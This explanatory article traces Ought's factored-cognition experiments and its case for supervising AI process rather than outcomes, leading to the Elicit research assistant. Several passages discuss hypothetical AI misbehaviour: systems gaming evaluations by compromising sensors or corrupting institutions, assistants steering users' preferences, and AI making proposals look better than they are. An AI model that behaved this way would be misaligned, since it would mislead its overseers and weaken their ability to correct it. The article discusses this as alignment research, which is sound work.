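# Elicit's founders on The Cognitive Revolution: from Ought's research to an AI research assistant

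## Ought's experiments in breaking reasoning into small steps, 2017 to 2020

Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller ran Ought, a nonprofit research lab founded in 2017, and its product Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds, summarises and extracts data from scientific papers. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, interviewed them in *The Reasoning Revolution with Ought's Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller*, released on 6 April 2023. They looked back on six years of experiments in breaking reasoning into small steps, the early ones with hardly any AI.

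### A lab before a product

Stuhlmüller had wanted to work on AI since his teens. After school he spent a year on a start-up that he hoped would make him rich enough to influence the field, but it didn't. He took a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT, then a postdoctoral post at Stanford, where he co-created a programming language for probabilistic machine learning. In an April 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, he recalled that he wanted to build tools that help people reason, and that a university was a poor place to do it because academics can't easily hire great engineers and have to organize their work around the next paper. He briefly tried a start-up again, but it was too early because nobody yet knew how to make machines do the thinking such a tool would need. A nonprofit lab could work on that problem in the meantime.

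On its early team page, Ought listed two outside researchers as board members and collaborators. Owain Evans worked on AI safety at Oxford, and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In a 2019 conference talk, Stuhlmüller said that developers know how to train a machine-learning system only when they have a clear metric or can easily give feedback on its output, a gap he wanted to close. Chess has a clear metric because a program wins or loses, but a system that advises on a medical treatment or a government policy may give a bad answer that the person who asked often can't distinguish from a good one.

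Byun joined in 2019 as chief operating officer, after working in financial technology and marketing. She had become interested in AI in 2015, when a close friend was struggling with her mental health and had nowhere to get help except a hospital. Byun thought software might one day help people work through overwhelming thoughts by breaking them into smaller ones. By 2019 she wanted to build something of her own. She told Latent Space that she was choosing between AI and cryptocurrency, and that the people in AI seemed a little nicer. A mutual friend introduced her to Stuhlmüller, whose research plan was close to the product she had in mind. The two then questioned each other in a shared document that grew to about 50 pages.

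### Factored cognition

Ought's research programme, called factored cognition, asked whether complex reasoning can be done in many small, mostly independent steps. Task decomposition, or splitting a hard task into smaller ones that people can do and check separately, is an old practice. Ought (2018) added the strict condition that the pieces be "small, mostly context-free", so that the people supervising them don't need to know the big picture. Someone solving one piece of a physics problem might not even know that the problem was about physics.

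The question "does creatine affect cognition?" could be divided among several workers. One searches for trials. Others each receive a single trial and record who took part. Another group gets only the results tables and copies out the scores for the creatine and placebo groups. A last worker weighs the collected findings and answers the question. If someone copies the creatine group's score from before the treatment instead of after it, a checker who knows nothing about creatine can catch the mistake in a minute by comparing the number with the table, though it would be very hard to notice in a finished paragraph.

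Other errors are harder to catch. If the search misses three trials that found no effect, the answer can be wrong even when every later step is flawless, so somebody has to check the search itself. It would be worse if most of the positive trials tested people who had gone without sleep, and the worker weighing the trials saw a column of effect sizes with no note about sleep. Each step would pass inspection even though one of them left out information that the next one needed.

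Ought did this work to advance AI alignment through iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal associated with Christiano. Developers start with a weak system that they trust, such as a model that imitates a person working for ten minutes. They let many copies cooperate on a harder problem (amplification), train a new model to imitate the whole group (distillation), and repeat. One attraction is the training data, since it is far easier to record thousands of people thinking for ten minutes than anyone thinking for ten years. But the scheme is useful only if groups of workers who each work briefly can match what other AI systems achieve. Otherwise, developers will have strong reasons to build something more capable and less trustworthy. Factored cognition was a bet that such groups could be capable enough, and people could test it before good language models existed.

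### Ten minutes each

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 2020) describes a relay that Ought ran between September and November 2018. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require both an insight and working code. One of the simpler puzzles is to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer got the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new programmer who had seen none of the earlier work took over.

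The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody fixed. The code had grown too large for anyone to understand it and find the bug in ten minutes. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by one part in a hundred million.

The score of four out of 40 is weaker evidence against working in relay than it looks. The players worked for a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many relays stopped early, and 15 of the puzzles got five turns or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone, and Goldhaber later told a reader that he couldn't say whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were the cause.

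One player recalled that he sometimes opened a ten-page document and spent his whole turn reading it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. So the method worked when someone had already found a good way to divide the problem, but finding one was most of the difficulty.

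### Judging an expert without reading the book

By October 2019, Ought's participants had switched from breaking down the production of an answer to breaking down the evaluation of an expert's answer. Byun told Latent Space that the experiments simulated life with more capable machines. One person read a whole text and stood in for the powerful AI system, while another, who could read only part of the text, had to judge the first person's work.

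In the lab's reading-comprehension version, an honest expert and a malicious one competed to persuade a judge who could see about 650 characters. The judge could ask sub-questions, each posing a smaller choice of the same kind, until somebody had to choose without asking more. Ought (2019) conceded that it had not yet shown that the honest answer would win consistently, even against a very strong liar. The staff had expected players to discover good strategies from rules and feedback alone, as people do in games, but the strategies did not appear on their own.

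Ought was a small lab, but its experiments had more than 60 participants, who worked a combined total of over 150 hours a week. It had also begun to test whether language models could break reasoning into steps, with 30% accuracy on one set of complex questions.

In the next and most careful trial, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether judges who each see only one step of an argument can together tell a true claim from a false one. An expert, in this case an Ought employee who had read the whole text of a film review, wrote a true or false claim about it, using only claims whose truth or falsity they were at least 90% sure of. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Judges saw either one subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims,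 and estimated the probability that it was true given that evidence. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no argument performed at chance. With the full two-level arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) was 91%, and its recall (the share of true claims accepted) was 42%. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake.

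But Ought picked that rule after seeing the data, and the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. How to combine their judgments therefore mattered enormously, as three of the rules that Ought compared show:

| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st-percentile judgment is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| the 25th-percentile judgment is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
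| the median judgment is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 1st percentile of seven or so judgments is practically the lowest, so the good result came from giving the most sceptical judge a veto. Under the more ordinary rules for combining judgments, the method did little better than chance, and Ought itself called it "brittle".

The failures are instructive. One false claim held that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults; one of them was a college graduate. Ought put the general problem in terms of probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. Then a judge can reasonably hold that

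P(S | q) > 0.6, while P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation seems to support the claim only when read without the rest of the review. The rebutting expert had 200 characters to show this, and the missing context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000. In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under the middle rule in the table, they had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. True claims could also be hard to support with a short quotation, because a reviewer may spend two paragraphs conveying that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence.

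Ought hoped that bigger trees would fix much of this, and that a five-level argument would one day let novices check claims about whole collections of books. The data gave little support for this. Judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones with one-level arguments, and ten true claims and one false one with two-level arguments, but some of the two-level judges had more text to read. The experiment did not settle whether depth helps at all, which was the most important question for the programme.

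### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole approach in a post he labelled a rant and described as deliberately one-sided. He granted that people divide some work very well, as on production lines, but argued that good ways of dividing a new problem are scarce, as anyone who has worked in a company of more than a dozen people knows. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows contract law. Together they usually produce a worse contract than one person who knew both would, despite centuries of financial incentive to do better. Solving alignment by decomposition requires splitting every subproblem that comes up, he argued, so the plan fails if people can't divide even one of them without losing some crucial consideration.

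Wentworth also cited the relay. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans's published record is more mixed. On one puzzle, players quickly built on one another's work to reach the right answer.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave the best reply. He had predicted the relay's troubles before anyone played it, including a slowdown of more than fiftyfold on one hard puzzle, so the result barely changed his view. He argued that human organisations are a poor guide to groups of AI copies. An organisation has to teach its procedures to each new employee, whereas developers could work out an elaborate protocol once and every copy would follow it. Wentworth accepted this point but added that if the protocol matters so much, testing protocols on people should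 be a high priority, and that he knew of nobody but Ought doing anything like it.

The computer scientist Wei Dai argued that economists mostly attribute the inefficiency of organisations to members' conflicting interests, which copies of one model needn't have. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still fall short. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, yet they had plenty of coordination problems. He also worried that workers in a large tree would pass the most persuasive answers upwards, true or not, even if everyone was honest. Dai thought Wentworth was overconfident, though he was also sceptical that the scheme would work.

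The evidence from experiments with people favors Wentworth, and the film review experiments support him more than the relay does. The arguments about film reviews had only a few steps, but judges still made mistakes because none of the pieces they saw contained the decisive context. Shah's protocol remained untested, so both positions are open to doubt.

However, a research assistant needs much less than an alignment scheme does. It only has to split up one kind of work, which scientists were already splitting up. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that they hand a graduate student a pile of papers and ask which ones have a large enough population and study the right disease, and what outcomes they report. Ought built Elicit around supervising the reasoning process, and by 2022 was describing it as "an implementation of factored cognition".

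## The argument for supervising process rather than outcomes, 2022 to 2023

Stuhlmüller and Byun published the reasoning behind Elicit's design in April 2022, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Developers can train or check an AI system on its final result only (outcome supervision) or on the steps it takes (process supervision). The founders wanted developers to move towards process supervision soon, before outcome supervision became too entrenched to replace. They said the post had almost no new ideas, and mostly credited any it did have to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind.

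### From MuZero to the space telescope

People trust some things because they have watched similar things work, and others because they understand how the parts fit together. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they knew its modules and its deployment plan. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can reason about the surrounding sediment. Its iron-bearing minerals record the state of the earth's magnetic field when they settled.

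Ought put MuZero at the outcome end of the spectrum. MuZero is a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without being taught the rules. One network turns what it observes into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and a third estimates the state's value and the best next moves. Training adjusts all the networks together towards whatever wins, so the internal state needn't correspond to anything a player would recognise, even though the design appears to include a readable model of the game.

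A purely process-based question-answering system would use separately trained networks to write search queries, extract relevant passages from the results and shorten long answers. Each network would learn from people demonstrating or rating that one task. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browses the web to answer questions, falls between purely process-based and purely outcome-based systems because it learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated final answers.

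The founders illustrate the difference with a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns which past hires and product launches made money, while a process-based one learns to make decisions that a supervisor with good tools and plenty of time approves of beforehand. A mixed system might draw up a shortlist the supervisor would approve, then choose the option with the highest predicted profit.

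### Outcomes that arrive late and outcomes that mislead

The short-term argument is about which abilities AI acquires first. A developer who wants a model to keep people watching videos gets feedback within minutes, but one who wants it to predict a vaccine's effects over 30 years would wait 30 years for a single result. If developers train only on outcomes, AI will get good at persuasion and engagement long before it gets good at forecasting, policy or alignment research, where people would most want help while AI is advancing quickly. With process supervision, a supervisor can judge today whether a forecast rests on sensible evidence and assumptions.

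A supervisor can still approve a bad process. The founders described how one of them might decide whether to take iron supplements: clarify the question, search for papers, exclude studies that tested the wrong people, weren't randomised or had a high risk of bias, and synthesise the rest. Medical researchers have a fair idea which of those rules matter. Nobody has comparable evidence about how to forecast three decades ahead, so process supervision for such forecasts would mostly teach a model to reason the way its supervisors already do.

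The founders' long-term worry was that AI systems would game their evaluations. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects we'd dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies, which don't fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. This hardly matters while a system is weak, but it might be easier for a much more capable system to raise its score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing its job, and training would then reinforce that behavior. If developers instead chose each component because they had reasons to think it would do its job well, there would be no overall score to game.

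The founders also argued that whichever approach took hold would be hard to dislodge, and that outcome supervision would be much harder to dislodge than process supervision. Training all the parts of a working system together can almost always improve a chosen metric. But the parts then gradually stop performing their intended functions, until nobody can interpret them in isolation. Computer vision and language processing had already moved from structured systems to jointly trained ones, which worked much better.

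Their account of how process supervision might become entrenched is weaker. They imagined a system in which one component reviews every proposed change and rejects those that would blur the parts' roles. A reader of the post asked why anyone would install such a rule when all the commercial pressure is against it. He suggested that modular systems could prevail by costing less instead, since many robots can share one general-purpose vision network. That seems more likely to work, because it rewards the people who would have to adopt it. Another reader doubted that process-based systems stay easy to understand as they grow. He thought he could predict the failures of a model trained for a known outcome better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code.

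The founders thought either process-based or outcome-based systems could still prevail, and said it would probably be enough if most systems were largely process-based by the time AI transformed the economy. If early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want to switch to process-based ones for the most important uses, but they could do so only if somebody had already worked out how.

### Where the steps come from

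Process supervision requires steps to supervise, and factored cognition was meant to supply them by breaking a long task into smaller ones. People can then demonstrate each smaller task and rate attempts at it. A developer can split the long task, or a model can, since deciding how to split it is itself a task.

In an online Q&A in August 2022, Ought gave the example of asking whether a trial was double-blind. This breaks down into two questions, whether the participants knew who was getting the treatment and whether the researchers did. To answer the first, the system checks whether there was a placebo by finding the paragraphs that discuss placebos. For this last step, a small model classifies a single paragraph by whether it mentions a placebo, and returns a confidence level with the phrases it relied on.

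The lab called this "interpretability-by-construction". Developers assemble a system from small models whose jobs they know, instead of training a large model and then trying to discover what it has learned. Small models on narrow tasks also have less capacity to hide knowledge or scheme unnoticed. However, as in the film review experiments, the context that decides the answer may lie outside the piece a model is given.

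Ought conceded in the same discussion that it probably couldn't avoid end-to-end training, which it called "ML's magic juice", but thought that using less of it would help. The April post included a similar admission about neural networks in general, because training sets each layer to whatever makes the whole network perform well. Process supervision is therefore a matter of degree. However finely a developer divides the work, every branch still ends in a black box, so the post's phrase "safety by construction" is too strong.

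### School mathematics

In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published what they called the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

The most outcome-based version learned from final answers. The model wrote 96 attempts at each problem, the researchers trained it on those with the right answer, and the cycle repeated. The process-based version learned to imitate solutions that people had written out step by step. In some runs the researchers added a reward model, a second model that scores attempts so the system can favour the best ones. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human raters found a mistake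 in the reasoning.

| What the model learned from | Reward model | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Trained on individual steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

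The two approaches were about equally good at getting correct answers, but they differed in the quality of the reasoning. Outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human input per problem, while the written solutions ran to hundreds. One outcome-trained model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but on the way it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. They rest on 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether both raters or just one had to spot the error.

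Reward models trained only on final answers surprisingly agreed with human judgments of individual steps more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels they had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Training a model against such a reward model reduced faulty reasoning to 5.5% without anyone labelling a step, so in school mathematics outcome supervision can provide much of the benefit expected from process supervision.

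They cautioned against expecting the same result in other domains. A bad step in arithmetic usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers tends to reward good steps too. But an assistant trained to maximise user satisfaction could steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If supervisors instead rated each action on its merits, a later change in users' preferences would not increase the assistant's reward. This is a more exact version of the founders' claim about gaming. The experiment couldn't test it, because nobody can manipulate an answer key, but it did support the weaker claim that supervising steps produces sounder reasoning.

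### Questions about scientific papers

In its plans for 2022, Ought said Elicit would succeed if it greatly increased the amount of good reasoning in the world and if it was a scalable system made of tasks people could understand. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), by Reppert, Rachbach and other Ought staff, including Byun and Stuhlmüller, reported progress on the second goal. It described how a developer improves such a system. The developer starts with a crude division of the task, runs it on papers with known answers, finds the step that failed, divides or repairs that step, and repeats the process. The team also built ICE, a tool that records every call to the language model so that a developer can trace a wrong answer to its source.

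The researchers started from the method Elicit then used, in which one model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and another answered the question from the top paragraph alone. This method correctly determined whether a trial had used a placebo for 71% of 48 trials. According to the researchers' diagnosis, every trial it got wrong did have a placebo, and the ranking step had missed the passage where this was clearest. The new program applied the question to every paragraph and combined the answers. It also listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any of them looked like a placebo group. Accuracy rose to 98%. On the harder task of describing the placebo, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 trials.

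The ICE records showed that nearly all the improvement in spotting placebos came from asking about every paragraph. The more elaborate reasoning about groups contributed almost nothing, because whenever the model found a likely placebo this way, it also concluded that participants might have been able to tell. A crude search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, so simple yes-or-no results like the 98% provide little evidence about the value of careful decomposition. The same search scored only 10% on the descriptions, so the language model did contribute there.

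The better evidence comes from a vaguer task, finding out how well the participants in each group stuck to their treatment. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% after the researchers improved the choice of paragraphs and showed the model examples of experts' answers. The same method then raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on 100 questions about language-processing papers, a field it hadn't been designed for.

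Reppert and colleagues also explained why separate calls can be more trustworthy than a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. A model may write out its reasoning but reach the answer without relying on it. If a developer passes the written reasoning to a second call that has no other information for solving the task, the reasoning must have contributed to the result.

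They didn't compare their programs with a model trained end to end on the same questions. They thought process supervision was ahead only because language models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless the tools became much better.

### A checker for every line

The most encouraging result came from OpenAI four months later. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used models built on GPT-4 and the MATH dataset, which is much harder than GSM8K. One model generated many solutions to each problem, a reward model chose one, and the researchers counted how often the chosen solution had the right answer.

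To train the process-supervised reward model, people marked the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels. The reward model learned to estimate the probability p that each step was correct, and scored a solution with n steps by multiplying the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one of them falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08, so a single bad step can give an otherwise convincing solution a low score.

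With the process-supervised reward model, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process-supervised model as the number of candidate solutions grew. The two models had learned from different data, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% to outcome supervision's 63.8%, but its lead was smaller on the competition problems among them, at 53.2% to 49.1%.

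This looks inconsistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that process and outcome supervision performed about equally well on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of process supervision. The step labels in the earlier study covered 1,560 solutions, and Lightman and colleagues' data suggested that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision.

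The result bears mainly on entrenchment. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up to use a safer method, and Lightman and colleagues reported a negative one for process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the same claim, with the qualification "at least in the math domain". If the safer method also performs better, competition between companies will spread it. Lightman and colleagues cited the founders' post when they called process supervision "inherently safer", but they didn't test that. They never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either reward model, so it had no chance to learn how to exploit one.

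None of these experiments tested the short-term claim either. The founders had recommended process supervision for questions whose answers arrive decades late or never, but the experiments all used questions with known answers. Uesato's labellers had a reference solution, OpenAI's had the correct final answer, and Ought's developers always knew the right answer when they repaired a failing step.

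### Byrnes's critique

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). He imagined asking an AI system for a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The system thinks, prints a first step (list the technical approaches and what their parts cost), thinks again, prints a smaller step (search every paper and patent), and so on, while people audit a random sample of the printouts. Although the printouts look like a process, each one is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, so the name "process-based supervision" seemed to him "almost a shell game".

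Byrnes came to see that "process-based supervision" covered two proposals. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) had described one of them and cited the founders' post. In Karnofsky's version, the AI may think for hours in ways no human can follow, provided it can't affect the outside world while it thinks. It then proposes an action, and supervisors sometimes rate the proposal without carrying it out. The rating changes only the thinking that led to that proposal, so training never rewards the AI for the results of its earlier actions. Byrnes read Ought's version as depending on limits to how much hidden thinking goes into each step, and he aimed his critique at Karnofsky's version.

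Byrnes agreed that Karnofsky's version solves a real problem. An AI that did better at its task by grabbing a little money or influence would get no reward for doing so. But the AI would still learn to make its proposals look better than they are, and it might develop unintended long-term goals.

Byrnes's stronger complaint was that supervising process would make AI less capable. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which its factory tempers steel. That might be a brilliant idea, but an auditor can't tell it from a thousand similar emails without knowing most of what has happened in the project so far. Or suppose the AI proposes buying a laser safety standard for $225 to clear up its uncertainty. The auditor has no way of knowing whether it is uncertain. Supervisors would also reject good moves they can't understand, such as move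 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against a Go champion. Byrnes thought the loss of capability could eventually be so large that the AI would accomplish nothing significant, though he allowed that for the systems of 2023 there might be no loss, or even a gain.

He hedged these claims heavily. He assumed that advanced AI would learn by reinforcement somewhat as a human brain does, and said his conclusions might not hold for language models. In January 2025 he updated the post to note that people now also called the idea MONA, after a newer training method, and that September he added the term to the title.

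One of his remarks does apply to Ought. He wrote that if developers allow only a little hidden thinking in each step, he stops worrying that the AI will suddenly turn on them but starts to doubt that it can do much useful work. That objection is serious for designing aeroplanes. It is less serious for a literature review, because a checker can open the paper and find the supporting sentence, and a conclusion that nobody can follow is of little use to the scientist who has to defend it.

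## The 2023 interview and Elicit's move from nonprofit to company

Elicit began as a forecasting tool. Byun told Latent Space that she and Stuhlmüller had first considered literature review but dropped it because they expected many others to build tools for it. They chose geopolitical forecasting instead, with questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. She dated the decision to build a product to the start of 2021, though the forecasting tool was already in use when Ought published *Judgmental forecasting today* in October 2020.

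People make judgmental forecasts from their beliefs about the world when an event is too rare, or the data too thin, for statistics. Users of the early Elicit divided a question into parts, gave probabilities for ranges of outcomes and added notes explaining them. Elicit drew the resulting curve and calculated what else those probabilities implied. Ought planned for language models to suggest subquestions, and eventually entire breakdowns of a question, for the forecaster to check. Ought called this a "proving ground" for delegating thinking to AI safely.

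The plan changed after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in June 2020. Ought had assumed that people needed help turning vague beliefs into probabilities, but found that the main obstacle was the research behind a forecast. GPT-3 could do many small research tasks after seeing a few examples. By December, Byun (posting as jungofthewon, 2020) was recruiting testers in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* for features that found publications and datasets or split a vague query into subquestions.

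The founders then spent months working alongside researchers and trying out workflows, including ways to find experts and to ask better research questions. Their landing page had almost no information, but people signed up, and the founders used a form to ask them why. People in every field answered that they needed help with literature reviews. Byun told Latent Space that this had sounded hard and she hadn't wanted to work on it. She agreed to try if the team released a feature every week and doubled its users every month, so that they would find out quickly if the idea was bad.

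Stuhlmüller built the first version in a weekend. It answered a question with a list of claims loosely drawn from papers, many of them irrelevant, and the team hung printouts of the results on the wall to shame itself into improving them. Over one month in early 2022, Ought added features including sorting by date or citations, a keyword filter and an export format for reference lists (Ought, 2022). Monthly users rose from about 1,500 around the start of 2022 to about 10,000 that August and more than 200,000 in September 2023, doubling roughly every three months. This growth was fast but well short of Byun's target.

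### One question, many small tasks

In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller described how Elicit handled a researcher's question about creatine and cognition in early 2022. Elicit searched scholarly databases for papers close in meaning to the question, even if they used different words. For each paper, a language model read the abstract and wrote a one-sentence answer to the question. GPT-3 classified the abstract as a yes or no answer, and a separate model identified randomised controlled trials. Elicit also extracted each study's participants, location, treatment and measured outcomes. If the user selected the most useful papers, Elicit searched their references and the later papers that cited them to find more.

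Stuhlmüller told Latent Space in 2024 that the search step picked about 400 candidate papers, which Elicit then had to rank. Such systems had usually scored each paper separately. He thought it worked much better to show a model the whole list, because a paper's value depends on what else is available and users don't want ten nearly identical papers at the top.

Because the tasks were separate, the team could fix one without changing the others. Early models were so geared toward answering the user's question that their summaries went beyond the abstract. In early 2023 an intern fixed this with constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that trains a model to follow written principles. One of Elicit's principles was that everything in a summary must appear in the abstract. For extracted data, a second model sometimes estimated how likely the first one's answer was to be right.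 Elicit flagged doubtful entries so that users would check them first. When one of the hosts said he had found such estimates unreliable, Byun replied, without giving figures, that Elicit's were "pretty calibrated", though this varied by model.

### The interview of April 2023

Labenz talked to the founders for almost two hours. The Cognitive Revolution's show notes list the subjects they covered, with a heading and a time for each, but don't include the founders' answers, so the fuller statements below come from other years.

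About nine minutes into the interview, the founders looked back on six years of experiments in "composable thinking" (thinking assembled from separate pieces). A heading a few minutes later describes eliminating errors as a challenge that human and AI systems share. Ought had faced this challenge in both its relay and film review experiments. Stuhlmüller saw little difference between the two kinds of system. In 2024 he told Latent Space that if good models had existed in 2017, Ought could have run the same experiments with models instead of people.

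The next main subject was "interpretability by construction", Ought's case for building systems from small, well-understood models. By 2024 Stuhlmüller defended this mainly as a way to find faults. If Elicit gives a bad answer, the team can look for the step that failed, such as the one that finds the relevant paragraph. If a single large model stops finding a fact after an update, he said, "you're kind of at a loss." This is a good reason to build a product that way, but it is a much smaller claim than the 2022 claim about safety, and finding the broken step helps only after somebody has noticed that the answer is wrong.

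About 51 minutes in, the conversation turned to an assembly line for knowledge work. Byun and Stuhlmüller had described something similar in their OECD essay, in which a researcher runs a "laboratory" of AI assistants. Some assistants do an intern's work, such as copying references out of papers. Others apply more expertise than the researcher has, or divide up work and check the results. The researcher can open any subtask to see what went wrong.

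Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) explains how such a line could get cheaper. Ought wanted to record every call its software made to a language model. After 1,000 or 100,000 runs of an expensive multi-step process, it could train a new model on the recorded results and use that model instead. This is the distillation step of Christiano's scheme, using data from a working product. It also makes the process less interpretable, because the new model produces in one step what used to take several visible steps.

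OpenAI had released GPT-4 three weeks before the episode came out, and the notes call its impact "significant". A year later Byun was more measured, telling Latent Space that GPT-3 had made such tools possible, while GPT-4 made an existing product more accurate and able to answer harder questions. The version of GPT-4 that reads images did make one large difference, because it could extract data from tables in papers.

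The last long segment was about uncertainty over AI and reasons for hope. Ought had explained its optimism in 2022, when a reader of its plans asked whether less careful or less altruistic people would misuse Elicit. Ought expected to reduce existential risk on balance by improving people's thinking about such risks and by moving developers towards systems that are easier to align. It admitted that Elicit might also speed up AI development a little, but argued that if Elicit was useful enough for that to matter, it would be just as useful for safety research.

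That argument is incomplete because, even if Elicit is equally useful to both groups, the net effect depends on how many people in each group use it and what they do with the time they save. Ought conceded that it was not yet supporting safety research very well and said it was working on that. In 2023, the company included OpenAI in a list of some of its best-known users.

### Why build a product

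Byun told Latent Space that she and Stuhlmüller were "product people at heart". They wanted to help people more directly than by publishing research, which helps only if somebody else builds it into something people use.

Ought had given better reasons in its August 2022 Q&A. During the experiments with people, choosing a task had felt about as hard as choosing a method. The staff could have studied essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and when an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was bad or the task was needlessly hard. Building a product for users settles which task to work on. It also attracts people who care about good reasoning and want to apply it to hard problems, and a lab needs such people if it builds its system from steps humans endorse. If a process-based product worked better than its rivals, other developers would copy the design even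 if they didn't care about safety.

The first reason is the strongest because it addresses a weakness in Ought's record, which the relay's unexplained failures showed. With Elicit, the lab could at least find out whether a method worked for the job people wanted done.

In November 2022 Ought warned that building too many "crowd-pleasing widgets" would leave it with too little progress in showing that process-based systems work, while too much research would at best prove that such systems are interesting in theory. Its product managers constantly faced smaller versions of this choice. Short answers make a product feel magical, but showing how it reached them gives users a reason to trust it. Working around the weaknesses of current models helps users today, but the next model may make that work pointless.

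In the August Q&A, Ought had added that the most useful feature for customers may not teach anyone anything about alignment, and that sometimes the best way to fix a product is to use a bigger model. It thought combining research and product had been good for both so far, but imagined that making good choices would be harder "if we were a for-profit".

### The spin-off

Thirteen months later, on 25 September 2023, Ought announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. It kept an equity stake in Elicit, but its board did not publish the size of the stake or the sale price.

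Ought's board, rather than the founders, made the decision to sell. Its members were Evans, Christiano and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. They had no financial conflicts of interest in the new company, though Evans and Christiano were long-standing collaborators of the lab. They took advice from nonprofit lawyers and obtained an independent valuation. The board said it approved the sale because Elicit could raise more money as a company and because the stake made the deal prudent for Ought. It expected Ought to do very little for the next few years, and said the lab might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to investors.

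Elicit raised $9 million in seed funding, led by Fifty Years, a venture capital firm that backs early-stage science and technology companies. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ought had instead relied on grants from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and others, and Ought (2022) described its funders as motivated mainly by ensuring that AI goes well for the world. Venture capitalists were more interested in revenue, and Stuhlmüller recalled that many of them said researchers had no money and asked why he didn't build a legal assistant.

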